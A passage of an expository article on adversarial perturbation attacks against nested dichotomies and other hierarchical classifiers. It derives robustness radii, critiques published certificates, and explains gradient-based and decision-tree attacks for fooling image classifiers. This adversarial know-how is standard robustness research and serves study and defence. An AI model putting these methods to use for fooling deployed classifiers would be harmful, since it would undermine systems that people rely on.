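# Adversarial perturbation attacks on nested dichotomies and other hierarchical classifiers

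## What are nested dichotomies and adversarial perturbations?

A nested dichotomy sorts inputs into many classes by combining models that each separate only two categories. It arranges the classes in a binary tree. The model at the top assigns each input to one of two groups of classes, and further models split those groups until every leaf holds a single class. Statisticians used the technique with logistic regression before machine-learning researchers adopted it in the early 2000s.

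An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to change a classifier's answer. In a photograph, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Most research on these perturbations concerns flat classifiers, which are single models that score all the classes at once and pick the class with the highest score. Far fewer papers cover classifiers that use a tree of decisions.

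### A tree for four classes

For four classes (car, truck, cat and dog), one possible tree first separates vehicles from animals, then car from truck and cat from dog. Each of the three branching points needs its own binary model, called a node classifier. *Ensembles of Nested Dichotomies for Multi-Class Problems* (Frank and Kramer, 2004) explains that a tree for k classes always has k leaves and k − 1 branching points, so it needs k − 1 node classifiers whatever its shape.

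The models train on different sets of photographs. The top model trains on all of them, with "vehicle" and "animal" as its two labels. The car-or-truck model trains only on photographs of cars and trucks, so the two probabilities it returns for a picture of a dog mean very little, even though they still add up to one.

What each node classifier estimates is therefore a conditional probability: how likely the input is to be a car, given that it is a vehicle at all. Multiplying these along the path from the top of the tree to a leaf gives a probability for the class at that leaf. For the dog:

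p(dog | x) = p(animal | x) × p(dog | x, animal)

This is the product rule. It scores every class in this way and picks the class with the highest product.

Suppose x is a photograph of a dog leaning out of a car window. The top model gives 0.55 to vehicle and 0.45 to animal. The vehicle model gives 0.52 to car and 0.48 to truck, and the animal model gives 0.90 to dog and 0.10 to cat. The products are 0.286 for car, 0.264 for truck, 0.405 for dog and 0.045 for cat, which add up to one. Dog has the largest product, so the product rule predicts dog.

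Top-down routing is a faster way to classify with the same tree. It follows the more probable branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, without evaluating the other branches. Here it goes to vehicle (0.55) and then to car (0.52), so it predicts "car", while the product rule predicts a different class from the same probabilities. In a balanced tree over 1,000 classes, top-down routing runs about ten node classifiers, while scoring every class by the product rule runs all 999.

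Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks*, describe the weakness of each rule. Under top-down routing, a single mistake makes the final answer wrong because no later decision can undo it, and the route is not guaranteed to end at the most probable class. The product rule avoids hard decisions, but small errors in the factors build up as the path gets longer. They built a tree of logistic regressions for an object-recognition dataset with 1,000 classes and cut it off at increasing depths. The probabilities were good at depth one, but the tree became more under-confident as depth increased, and the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) grew roughly in line with depth. Correcting the tree's final output with a separately fitted model raised accuracy on that dataset from 27.4% to 33.1%, so the accumulated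 error had been causing wrong answers as well as inaccurate probabilities.

### Which tree?

Nothing forces the vehicle/animal split. A tree could just as well separate car from the other three classes, then cat from the remaining two, then truck from dog. Frank and Kramer count the possibilities by adding one class at a time. A tree over k − 1 classes has 2k − 3 nodes, leaves included, and the new class can join at any of them. The number of trees is therefore

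(2k − 3)!! = (2k − 3) × (2k − 5) × … × 3 × 1

which gives 3 trees for three classes, 15 for four and 105 for five. For ten classes it gives 34,459,425. Many of these trees share node classifiers, because the same two groups of classes can face each other in different trees, but that does not rescue an exhaustive search. By Frank and Kramer's formula there are 25 distinct two-group problems for four classes, and for ten classes the formula comes to 28,501.

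Each tree involves different binary problems, so different trees will usually give different probabilities for the same input. The older statistical advice was to use a nested dichotomy only where knowledge of the subject made one set of splits compelling. Frank and Kramer instead proposed treating all trees as equally likely when there is no reason to trust one over another, drawing some at random and averaging their class probabilities. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes and logistic regression at the nodes, accuracy rose from 52.3% with a single random tree to 71.4% with five trees, 76.1% with twenty and 76.9% with forty. Twenty trees were enough to come close to the best result on most of their datasets.

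The gain is smaller when compared with applying the learning method directly to all the classes. With logistic regression, ensembles of twenty nested dichotomies scored higher on 16 of 21 datasets, but only four of those wins were statistically significant. The evidence is stronger with C4.5, a decision-tree learner: the ensembles won on 18 datasets and lost on 2, and nine of the wins were significant.

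Later work has mostly tried to build better trees. One method keeps the two groups at each node as equal in size as possible, which limits depth and training time but still leaves 113,400 possible trees for ten classes. Another groups classes whose average inputs lie close together, and produces exactly one tree for a given dataset. Leathart, Pfahringer and Frank (2016), in *Building Ensembles of Adaptive Nested Dichotomies with Random-Pair Selection*, use the node classifier to decide which classes belong together. At each node they pick two classes at random, train a model to separate them, and group each remaining class with whichever of the two the model more often predicts for it. They then train a new model on the full split. This is meant to keep similar classes together for as long as possible. Handwritten fives and sixes, for example, are hard to tell apart, so a tree that separates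 them at the top gives its most important node a hard problem. On letter recognition with logistic regression, single trees of this kind reached 67.7% accuracy, against 53.1% for random ones.

*Ensembles of Nested Dichotomies with Multiple Subset Evaluation* (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simpler improvement, which is to try several candidate splits at each node and keep the one whose model has the lowest training error. The paper also helps with vocabulary, since much the same structure is elsewhere called a filter tree, a conditional probability tree or a label tree.

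The choice of tree can make a large difference to accuracy. Dix-Matthews, Hodkiewicz and Polpo (2026), in *ndscape*, fitted all 945 possible trees to a small dataset that assigns pieces of glass to six types by their chemistry. The worst tree was right on 36.9% of the held-out samples and the best on 63.1%. The test set held only 30% of the 214 samples, so this gap comes to about 17 pieces of glass, and the best of 945 trees on so small a test will owe something to luck. A comparison between groups of trees is more reliable, and it shows the effect of the first split alone. Trees that began by splitting off one type of building glass averaged 57.7%, while trees that began with another type of building glass averaged 43.8%.

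None of the six standard selection methods tested picked a tree from the best-performing group, on this dataset or on five others, although some individual trees were good. In simulations with logistic regressions at the nodes, trees with shorter paths also gave predictions that varied less between training samples. This pattern disappeared with decision trees at the nodes. These results concern ordinary accuracy, not whether a tree's shape also affects how easily an attacker can fool it.

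### Three designs

The phrase "hierarchical classifier" covers more than one kind of system, which makes the results of attacks harder to compare. The photograph of the dog in the car shows how these systems differ.

A flat classifier scores all four classes at once. Suppose its scores equal the products above: 0.286 for car, 0.264 for truck, 0.405 for dog and 0.045 for cat. It predicts "dog", and nothing in its structure groups cars with trucks.

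A label-mapped classifier is that same flat classifier followed by a lookup table. If the model predicts "dog", the table maps it to "animal", and the system outputs "animal". The broad category (the coarse class) depends only on which exact class (the fine class) scored highest. The two vehicle scores add up to 0.55, more than half, but their sum doesn't affect the answer.

A top-down tree chooses the coarse class first. Once its top model chooses vehicle, the only possible answers are car and truck. These trees need not be binary. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) built one for road signs in which the first stage identifies the sign's shape and a second model chooses among the signs of that shape. If the shape is an octagon, a stop sign is almost the only option.

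On the same photograph, with scores that agree to three decimal places, the label-mapped classifier predicts an animal and the top-down tree predicts a vehicle. A nested dichotomy can behave like either one, depending on the decision rule. With top-down routing, it is a top-down tree. Under the product rule, it computes four scores through the tree and picks the highest, much as a flat classifier does.

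### Why use a tree at all?

People first used nested dichotomies because some learning methods handle only two classes. A nested dichotomy extends any such method to many classes, provided the method outputs probabilities. Other ways of combining binary models need an extra step to produce class probabilities, while a tree gives them by multiplying the probabilities along the path to each class. Each node also handles a smaller problem than the whole, and a person can trace a wrong answer down the tree to the node where the error occurred.

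Even so, trees have generally been less popular than training one model per class or one per pair of classes, because results depend heavily on the choice of splits. Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeNeDiF-OOD* that this drawback goes away when the categories are already nested. Their example is MonuMAI, a mobile app that classifies monuments in users' photographs into four architectural styles. Users also submit many other kinds of images, and the app often detects arches and columns in them.

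Their remedy is a chain-shaped nested dichotomy with five categories and therefore four node classifiers. The first classifier rejects anything that is not an ordinary colour photograph. The second rejects photographs without a building, the third rejects buildings that are not monuments, and the fourth rejects monuments in unfamiliar styles. Only images that pass all four are then classified by style.

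On 6,354 test images, the chain made the right decision to accept or reject 94.2% of the time, against 77.5% for the app's original check, which rejected an image if it found no architectural elements. Accuracy overstates how well both systems work, since 5,316 of the images deserved rejection and a program that rejected everything would score 83.7%. Of the images the chain accepted, 88.2% belonged (its precision), against 41.3% for the original check. But the chain kept only 76.3% of the monuments it should have kept (its recall), down from 89.9%. Each filter is right on 92% to 94% of its own test images, but a genuine monument has to get past all of them, and in top-down routing like this a mistake at any step can lose it.

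Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues also suggest that such a chain should help against adversarial inputs, since these would have to pass several filters with different training. That is plausible for an attacker who wants an image accepted. The paper's test does not settle the question, because the images came from users' uploads and public collections, and no category consisted of computed perturbations.

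### Adversarial perturbations

To compute a perturbation, an attacker starts from an input x and looks for a change δ such that x + δ gets a different answer. Any input will get a different answer if it changes enough, so the interesting quantity is the smallest change that works. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write the problem as a constrained minimisation. With Fᵢ(x) for the score of class i:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to argmaxᵢ Fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ argmaxᵢ Fᵢ(x)

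This constraint only requires the top-scoring class to change, which makes the attack untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class y* beforehand, and the constraint becomes argmaxᵢ Fᵢ(x + δ) = y*. In an example from *Beware the Black-Box*, a targeted attack on a picture of a cat must make the classifier answer, say, "dog", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any answer but "cat". When classes are grouped into broad categories, the attacker can also aim to push the answer into a different category. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) focuses on that kind of mistake because earlier work had treated all misclassifications as equally bad.

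The robustness radius of the classifier at x is the size of the smallest successful δ. A successful attack puts an upper limit on this radius, since it can be no larger than the change the attacker found. A failed attack does not by itself prove anything about the radius. Some defences come with a proof that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction.

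The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ stands for a norm, a way of measuring size. Two common norms are l2 and l-infinity. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Changes with the same l2 size can have very different l-infinity sizes. In an image of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 0.01 gives an l2 size of 1 and an l-infinity size of 0.01. Turning one black pixel white also gives an l2 size of 1, but an l-infinity size of 1. Neither norm measures what a person would notice, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the norm a "crude proxy" for that. Attacks with stickers on a real stop sign are plainly visible and fall outside this definition.

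Most of the work on trees assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how changing each pixel affects its output. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may have to work from the model's answers alone. White-box access is the harsher test of a defence and usually the right one, because a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing the model may fail as soon as the model leaks.

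### From one gradient step to adversarial training

With white-box access the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. The fast gradient sign method uses only the direction. It moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss:

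x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss and y the class the attacker wants the model to abandon. The perturbation has an l-infinity size of ε.

Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose the top node of the four-class tree is a logistic regression over 10,000 pixel values, with a weight of either plus or minus 0.01 on each. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that counts against "vehicle" lowers the model's weighted sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. For the photograph of the dog in the car, this lowers the probability of "vehicle" from 0.55 to 0.31. A fifth of that change, about 0.002 per pixel, is enough to change the decision to "animal", and top-down routing then sends the photograph to a different model.

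One step is enough against a logistic regression, because the best direction is the same everywhere. A neural network's boundary curves, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever the accumulated change exceeds the permitted size, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point within the limit. The attacker fixes this limit in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it, rather than minimising the size of the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made PGD the standard test, argued that PGD is in effect the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information.

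Other methods, such as DeepFool, stay closer to the original problem. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes DeepFool as treating the boundary as locally straight, taking the shortest step across it, and repeating from the new point until the predicted label changes. All these methods need informative gradients. The output of a C4.5 decision tree, one of the two node models in Frank and Kramer's experiments, changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker must search another way.

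Adversarial training puts the attack to use as a defence. In ordinary training one adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the average loss on the training inputs. In adversarial training one reduces the average loss on the worst perturbed versions of those inputs:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately in practice. The outer minimum is the usual training procedure, with each input replaced by its perturbed version. The worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, so it is not obvious that this procedure should work. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* cites Danskin's theorem, a classical result which implies that following the gradient at the worst-case input reduces the worst-case loss, provided the functions are smooth and the inner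 maximum is exact. Many neural networks are not smooth enough, and PGD does not guarantee the exact maximum. The theorem is therefore more of a motivation than a guarantee, but the loss on perturbed inputs did fall steadily in the paper's experiments.

Adversarial training multiplies the computation required because every training step includes an attack. The same paper reports that a network needs more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs correctly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list a marked loss of accuracy as a drawback of both adversarial training and certified defences.

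## How does a tree of decisions change the attacker's problem?

To fool a flat classifier, an attacker must raise another class's score above that of the current class. In a tree with top-down routing, the attacker only needs to change one binary decision, as long as the input reaches the node that makes it. This condition gives an exact formula for the tree's robustness radius and explains why one published bound is correct but weaker than necessary.

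### The weakest decision on the path

In a nested dichotomy with top-down routing, each node v sends an input x down a branch f_v(x), and the prediction T(x) is the class at the leaf x reaches. A node v flips under a perturbation δ if f_v(x + δ) differs from f_v(x). Then δ changes the prediction exactly when at least one node on the path x takes flips.

If the perturbation flips none of the decisions on the input's original path, the perturbed input follows that path to the same leaf, so its predicted class doesn't change.

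Now suppose that one or more nodes on the old path flip, and consider the flipped node closest to the top. All the nodes above it still select their old branches, so x + δ reaches this node and takes the branch that x did not. The two branches lead to groups of classes with no member in common, so x + δ cannot end at the old class, whatever happens further down. Nodes lower on the old path may have flipped too, but x + δ never reaches them.

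A perturbation therefore succeeds if it flips any one of the path nodes, and the smallest successful perturbation is the smallest one that flips any of them. Write r_v(x) for the robustness radius of node v on its own, and P(x) for the set of nodes on the path of x. Then the radius of the whole tree is

R(x) = min over v in P(x) of r_v(x)

The proof holds for any norm and any models at the nodes, including logistic regressions, neural networks and C4.5 trees, and for nodes with more than two branches. It requires each class to appear at only one leaf. If two leaves had the same class, a flipped decision could move the input from one to the other, leaving its predicted class unchanged, and the formula would give only a lower bound on the radius.

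If every node on the path has a certified radius, the smallest of these is a certified radius for the tree. The tree has no certificate if even one node on the path lacks one.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a hierarchy has so many levels that each final group contains just one class. They set the certificate for each such group to infinity, because a classifier with only one possible answer always gives that answer. Every nested dichotomy ends in single-class groups like these. The infinite certificate is correct for each leaf, but it assumes that the perturbed input still reaches that leaf, and an attacker can change a nested dichotomy's prediction only by changing the input's route through the tree.

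### Four classes on a plane

This example applies the formula to an input with two values, x₁ and x₂. The top node sends the input to the A-or-B node if x₁ is above 0, and to the C-or-D node otherwise. The A-or-B node selects A if x₂ is above 0. The C-or-D node selects C if x₂ is above 0.3.

The point (0.8, 0.5) passes through two nodes, which send it to {A, B} and then to A. Moving it 0.8 to the left flips the top node, and moving it 0.5 down flips the A-or-B node. The formula gives a radius of min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5.

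Measuring the distance to each of the other three classes directly gives the same result. The distances use the l2 norm, and the nearest points lie on the boundary, so the attacker has to go slightly past them.

| Class | Region | Nearest point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | x₁ above 0, x₂ at most 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.5 |
| C | x₁ at most 0, x₂ above 0.3 | (0, 0.5) | 0.8 |
| D | x₁ at most 0, x₂ at most 0.3 | (0, 0.3) | 0.825 |

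D is the furthest away in Euclidean distance because the attacker has to move 0.8 left and 0.2 down, and √(0.8² + 0.2²) is about 0.825. Under the l-infinity norm, D is as close as C because only the largest single change counts, so the extra 0.2 does not add to the distance.

A flat classifier that divided the plane into the same four regions would have the same four classes at the same distances. The radius depends only on where the boundaries lie, and arranging the decisions in a tree does not by itself move them. The tree does let the attacker, or someone trying to prove a guarantee, split one search into several smaller ones. Any gain in robustness has to come from node classifiers that are harder to flip than the flat model they replace. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that this happens when each classifier has fewer labels to separate.

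### A bound that counts too many nodes

Chandrasekaran and colleagues derive a guarantee for top-down trees of their own. They consider a top classifier f¹ that passes each input to one of two final classifiers, f² or f³, and divide the attacker's options into three cases: change the decision of f¹, leave it alone and change the answer of f², or leave it alone and change the answer of f³. They then drop the requirement to leave f¹ alone, which can only make the attacker's task easier. This gives a lower bound on the perturbation the attacker needs:

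min ‖δ‖ ≥ min(‖δ₁‖, ‖δ₂′‖, ‖δ₃′‖)

Here δ₁, δ₂′ and δ₃′ are the smallest perturbations that succeed against f¹, f² and f³ separately. The bound is valid, but it does not account for which of the two final classifiers the input goes to. If the input goes to f², the third term is irrelevant, yet it can still be the smallest of the three.

At (0.8, 0.5), for example, the bound is min(0.8, 0.5, 0.2) = 0.2, although no perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes the tree's prediction. The 0.2 comes from the C-or-D node, which the tree doesn't run for this input. Moving the input down by 0.2 would change that node's answer from C to D, but the input would still be on the {A, B} side and the tree would still predict A.

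Taken literally, their formula gives an even weaker result. It defines δ₃′ as the smallest change after which f³ disagrees with the whole tree's original answer. If that answer was A and f³ can only return C or D, f³ disagrees without any change, so the bound is zero. But in the accompanying text they describe the bound as the smallest perturbation needed to attack each network individually, which fits the reading used above, where f³ has to change its own answer.

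The looseness matters more as the number of classes grows. In a balanced tree over 1,000 classes, the bound covers all 999 nodes instead of the ten or so on the path. If the node radii were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the smallest of ten would average about 0.09, and the smallest of 999 would average 0.001. Real node radii are not independent, so the actual gap could be much narrower. There is still no reason to accept any gap, because anyone who can evaluate the tree knows the path, and certifying ten nodes takes less computation than certifying 999.

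### Certificates that leave out the routing

A guarantee that counts too many nodes is weaker than it could be, but one that leaves out the step that decides which model answers can be false. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed the second problem in a related design, the cascade. A cascade holds several flat classifiers, each able to predict any class and each with its own method of certifying its predictions. It runs them in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that has a certificate at the given input, or the last model's answer if none does. People had treated the chosen model's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade.

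A certificate returned by a cascade of models can fail to hold for the cascade as a whole, even when each model's own certificates are correct. Suppose that at x the first model has no certificate, so the cascade moves on to the second, which predicts "dog" with a certificate. At a nearby point x′, the first model does have a certificate and predicts "cat", so the cascade stops there and returns "cat". The second model's certificate is still correct, since that model predicts "dog" at x′ too, but it doesn't guarantee that the cascade will reach the second model.

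Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap and tested it on existing cascades for handwritten digits and small photographs. They found an adversarial input within the supposedly safe distance for up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly with a certificate. One cascade gave correct, certified answers on 97% of the test set, but its accuracy under the attack was 11%.

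If the certificates for a top-down tree cover every node on an input's path, they also cover the decisions about which model runs next. If they cover only the last classifier, an attacker may still be able to change an earlier decision and send the input to a different classifier, as in a cascade. A published certificate for a hierarchy therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers the upper decisions or assumes they won't change.

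### Reaching a chosen class

A targeted attack generally has to flip more than one decision. For the tree to predict y*, the perturbed input must take the branch towards y* at every node on the path to y*. Decisions at nodes shared by the original and new paths must stay the same, and the decision at the node where the paths split must flip. At every later node on the new path, the perturbed input must take the branch towards y*, whichever branch the original input would have taken there.

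Against a flat classifier, the attacker has to make the score of the target class y* higher than the scores of all k − 1 other classes. With 1,000 classes, that is 999 conditions, compared with nine or ten in a balanced tree. The number varies much more between classes in an unbalanced tree. In a chain that splits off one class at a time, the attacker has to meet one condition to reach the first class split off, and 999 to reach either of the last two.

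In a flat network, raising the target's score helps with all 999 comparisons at once, and most of them may need no further change because the other classes were never close. The conditions in a tree come from separate models, and a change that satisfies one may undo another. Having fewer conditions to meet therefore doesn't necessarily make targeted attacks on balanced trees a hundred times easier.

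A variation on the planar example shows how badly the requirements at two nodes can conflict. Replace the C-or-D rule with one that selects D if x₁ + 0.1x₂ is above 0.2. At (0.8, 0.5) the sum is 0.85, so this node already selects D. An attacker who wants D can flip the top node by moving left 0.8 to x₁ = 0, but this lowers the sum to 0.05, and the C-or-D node then selects C. To get D, the attacker also has to raise x₂ from 0.5 to 2, which makes the total distance √(0.8² + 1.5²) = 1.7.

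A targeted attack must produce the right decision at every node on the path to the target class, so the smallest perturbation that works is at least as large as the largest distance any of those nodes requires, and can be much larger. An untargeted attack only has to change one decision on the current path, so the smallest perturbation it needs is exactly the smallest of the distances on that path.

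A similar difficulty arises with networks whose outputs form a code instead of giving one score per class. *JMA* (2024), a paper on targeted attacks, points out that most attack methods focus on raising the target class's probability. That is the best strategy against an ordinary flat network, but in general not against one with coded outputs, where the predicted class depends on the pattern across all the outputs.

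### A code with nothing to spare

A nested dichotomy is itself such a code, as Frank and Kramer noted when they compared it with other ways of combining binary models. Give each node one position in a row of symbols, with 1 for one branch and 0 for the other, and write X where the class does not depend on the node's answer. With the top node first, then the A-or-B node, then the C-or-D node, the four classes are

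A = 1 1 X, B = 1 0 X, C = 0 X 1, D = 0 X 0

An untargeted attack on A must change at least one of the two 1s. A targeted attack on D must produce 0s in the first and third positions. Changing an X has no effect, and the all-classifier bound is loose because it treats the X as part of the code.

Error-correcting output codes, one of the methods Frank and Kramer tested against nested dichotomies, use longer rows with deliberate repetition. In the original version, one trains a binary model for each position and predicts the class whose row differs from the models' outputs in the fewest positions. The exhaustive version for four classes has seven models, and any two rows differ in four positions. If the outputs match A's row exactly and an attacker flips one of them, the result differs from A's row in one position and from every other row in at least three. The attacker therefore needs at least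 two flips, whereas in a nested dichotomy one flip on the path is always enough.

In *Error-Correcting Tournaments*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar (2009) design a tournament between classes to withstand some wrong comparisons. The classes meet in pairs in several simultaneous knockout tournaments, and a weighted final decides among the winners. They prove that the result tolerates an adversary who controls a constant fraction of the comparisons. This adversary is stronger than most in one respect, because it can dictate the wrong answer to any comparison it controls.

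But both guarantees are about the number of wrong decisions, while an attacker on a real system is limited by the size of the perturbation. A single change to a photograph can flip the decisions of many binary models at once, especially if they all respond to the same features. Needing two flips instead of one forces the attacker to make a larger change only if the change that causes one flip doesn't also cause the other.

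### Nodes with no examples of the true class

When an attacker pushes an input across the top node's boundary, the tree sends it to models that were never trained on its class. Their training did not determine what they should output for it, just as training a model to distinguish cars from trucks does not determine what it should output for a dog.

In the planar example, suppose all the training points for C and D lie near x₁ = −1. A horizontal boundary at height 0.3 separates them, but so would a tilted line that crosses the same height at x₁ = −1. At x₁ = 0.8, the tilted line could pass well above or well below the point (0.8, 0.5). The distance of 0.2 that decided the all-classifier bound was therefore nearly arbitrary, because it measured the distance to a model's boundary in a region where that model had no training data.

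An untargeted attack on a top-down tree succeeds once the input enters the wrong group, so the later decisions don't matter. A targeted attack also depends on those decisions, which makes the size of the perturbation needed hard to predict. If the target is "truck", the perturbed dog may be classified as a truck with no further change, or it may be classified as a car until the attacker makes a much larger change. Good accuracy on cars and trucks does little to predict which will happen.

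Other designs based on binary models have the same weakness. One-versus-one classification trains a separate model for each pair of classes, so every input goes to many models that were never trained on its class. *Towards Ultimate Accuracy in Quantum Multi-Class Classification* (2026) lists unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar classes among the method's drawbacks, and adds that several models may assign high confidence to the same input.

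One remedy is to let each node reject inputs. *Hierarchical Few-Shot Object Detection* (2022) adds an "others" class to every node of a hierarchy and trains it on examples from outside the node's own classes. The system then compares products of probabilities along several branches, so a lower node can correct its parent's mistake. For the photograph of the dog in the car, the top model gives 0.55 to vehicle. If the vehicle model gives 0.90 to "others", car and truck share the remaining 0.10, and their products add up to 0.055. The dog's product is likely to be much higher.

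This means a targeted attacker's perturbed input must also keep the "others" score low in the wrong part of the tree. How much harder that is depends on how well the "others" class, which is trained on ordinary inputs, works on perturbed ones. Correcting an error also requires looking at more than one branch. A system that follows only the top model's choice could detect an error but would have no other answer.

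### When no decision flips

The path formula fails under the product rule. Suppose the top node gives 0.60 to {A, B}, the A-or-B node gives 0.55 to A, and the C-or-D node gives 0.80 to C. The products are 0.33 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.08 for D, so the product rule narrowly chooses A, as does top-down routing.

If a perturbation raises the C-or-D node's probability for C from 0.80 to 0.90 and leaves the other two nodes unchanged, the product for C rises to 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the product rule picks C. Any probability above 0.825 would have been enough. No node has flipped, because the C-or-D node already favoured C. The top node still favours {A, B} and the A-or-B node still favours A, so top-down routing still gives A. The attacker changed the product rule's answer using only a node that is off A's path and was trained on no examples of A.

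The all-classifier bound doesn't help here either, because it too is based on the smallest perturbation that flips some node. Under the product rule, a smaller perturbation can change the prediction.

A perturbation can also change the answer under top-down routing but not under the product rule. Suppose the top node gives 0.51 to {A, B}, the A-or-B node gives 0.95 to A, and the C-or-D node gives 0.60 to C. If a perturbation lowers the 0.51 to 0.49, top-down routing changes its answer from A to C. The product for A only falls from 0.485 to 0.466, while the product for C reaches 0.306, so the product rule still gives A. Neither rule is more robust in general, and a radius measured under one does not apply to the other.

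Poggi and Read (2026), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classifier Chains*, give an example from a related problem, in which a system attaches several yes-or-no labels to each input. Each leaf of their tree is a complete set of labels. The greedy path, which follows the likelier branch at each step, leads to a leaf with probability 0.252, but the best leaf has probability 0.288, even though its first branch has a probability of only 0.40. The probabilities of the later steps therefore multiply to 0.72 on the path to the best leaf and 0.42 on the greedy path. If a perturbation lowered the 0.40 below about 0.368 and left the later steps unchanged, the best leaf would become less likely than the greedy one, even though the first decision would still favour the same branch as before.

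Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that for any tree over three or more classes, there are problems on which top-down routing misses the most likely class even if every node makes the best possible binary decision. The photograph of the dog in the car is such a case if its probabilities are accurate, because vehicle is the right choice at the top node but dog is the most likely class. A prediction can therefore have a large robustness radius under top-down routing even when another class is more likely.

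The attacker still faces some limits under the product rule. A class's product cannot exceed the probability of any branch leading to it, so while the top node keeps {C, D} at 0.40, neither C nor D can exceed 0.40. In the first example above, changes in the C-or-D node could not have displaced A as the prediction if A's product had been more than 0.40. Leathart and colleagues make the related point, in their paper on random-pair selection, that a high probability on a wrong branch makes a correct final prediction unlikely.

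The products for all classes add up to one, so if the product for one class is above one half, no other class can match it. Every branch on its path must also have a probability above one half, so top-down routing picks the same class. A perturbation that leaves the product above one half therefore can't change the prediction under either rule, whatever it does to the rest of the tree. For a path of ten nodes, though, this requires the branch probabilities to have a geometric mean above about 0.933, and the trees that Leathart and colleagues tested became more under-confident with depth. Deep trees will often fail to meet this condition even on inputs they classify correctly.

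The product rule also affects what an attacker should try to increase. In their paper on calibration, Leathart and colleagues prove that the log-loss of a nested dichotomy on an input is the sum of the log-losses of the nodes on the path to its true class. Changing any other node therefore does not affect this loss. In the example with A at 0.33 and C at 0.32, an attack that maximises the loss would target the top node and the A-or-B node and ignore the C-or-D node, where a small increase was enough to put C ahead of A. To find that option, the attacker has to compare A's product with those of the other classes, which takes the same k − 1 comparisons as a flat classifier.

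Frank and Kramer recommend averaging over many trees to improve accuracy, and with averaging, the path formula for one tree no longer determines the prediction by itself. In an ensemble of twenty trees, changing the output of one tree can shift the average probability of any class by at most 0.05, and the gap between two classes by at most 0.10. To close a wider gap, an attacker has to affect several trees with the same perturbation. This is easier if the trees respond similarly to small changes, and they may respond very similarly because they share training data and sometimes the same binary problems.

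## How are attacks on top-down trees computed?

The smallest perturbation that fools a top-down tree is the smallest one that flips any decision on the input's path, so an attacker has to find the smallest change that flips each decision and compare them. The difficulty depends on the models at the nodes. If a node compares one pixel with a threshold, the attacker can calculate the necessary change directly from the threshold. If the node is a neural network that uses every pixel, the attacker needs gradients or a substitute for them.

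### Editing the features on a path

Ordinary decision trees, such as those built by C4.5, are the simplest case. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) described what was, to their knowledge, the first attack on them. These trees route inputs from the top down, as nested dichotomies do, but differ in that each node tests a single feature and several leaves can give the same class.

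Their attack starts at the leaf the input reaches. It moves up to the parent node and searches the parent's other branch for a leaf with a different class. If there is none, it climbs another level and searches again. Once it has a suitable leaf, it lists the tests that separate the old leaf from the new one and edits the features involved until each test gives the result the new leaf requires. (As printed, the pseudocode edits the features only after a loop that waits for the prediction to change. A working version has to make the edits inside the loop.)

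On handwritten digits, the tree attack changed the images by 1.05% on average, measured by the total change over all pixels. The attacks on the other models in the same comparison averaged 11.5%, but Papernot and colleagues chose that figure by tuning those attacks to similar sizes. The tree attack had no setting to adjust, so the difference doesn't show that decision trees are ten times easier to fool.

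The tree attack also does not search for the smallest change. Suppose the root tests whether pixel a is above 0.5. If it is not, the tree outputs "4". If it is, a second node tests whether pixel b is above 0.9, and the tree outputs "7" if so and "1" otherwise. An image with a = 0.52 and b = 0.20 is classified as "1". The search begins with the neighbouring leaf, "7", and raises b by just over 0.70. Lowering a by 0.02 would have been enough to get "4", but the search stops at "7" before it reaches the root.

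For a single decision tree, an exact search takes time proportional to the number of leaves. The tests on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box. The attacker computes the distance from the original input to each box by measuring how far each feature lies outside its interval and combining those amounts with the chosen norm. The robustness radius is the smallest distance to a leaf of a different class.

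### The cheapest flip, to first order

A nested dichotomy with logistic regressions or neural networks at its nodes has no single feature for an attacker to edit. "Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on Nested Dichotomies Classification Systems", by Ismail Alkhouri, Alvaro Velasquez and George Atia, addresses this design. The University of Central Florida lists it as a workshop paper from October 2021. The list also includes related papers by Alkhouri, Atia and others on two-stage classifiers, multi-level fault detection and hierarchical image classifiers. Two of the titles name convex programming as the method.

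The derivation below uses only the definition of a nested dichotomy and a standard approximation, and does not describe the 2021 paper's algorithm.

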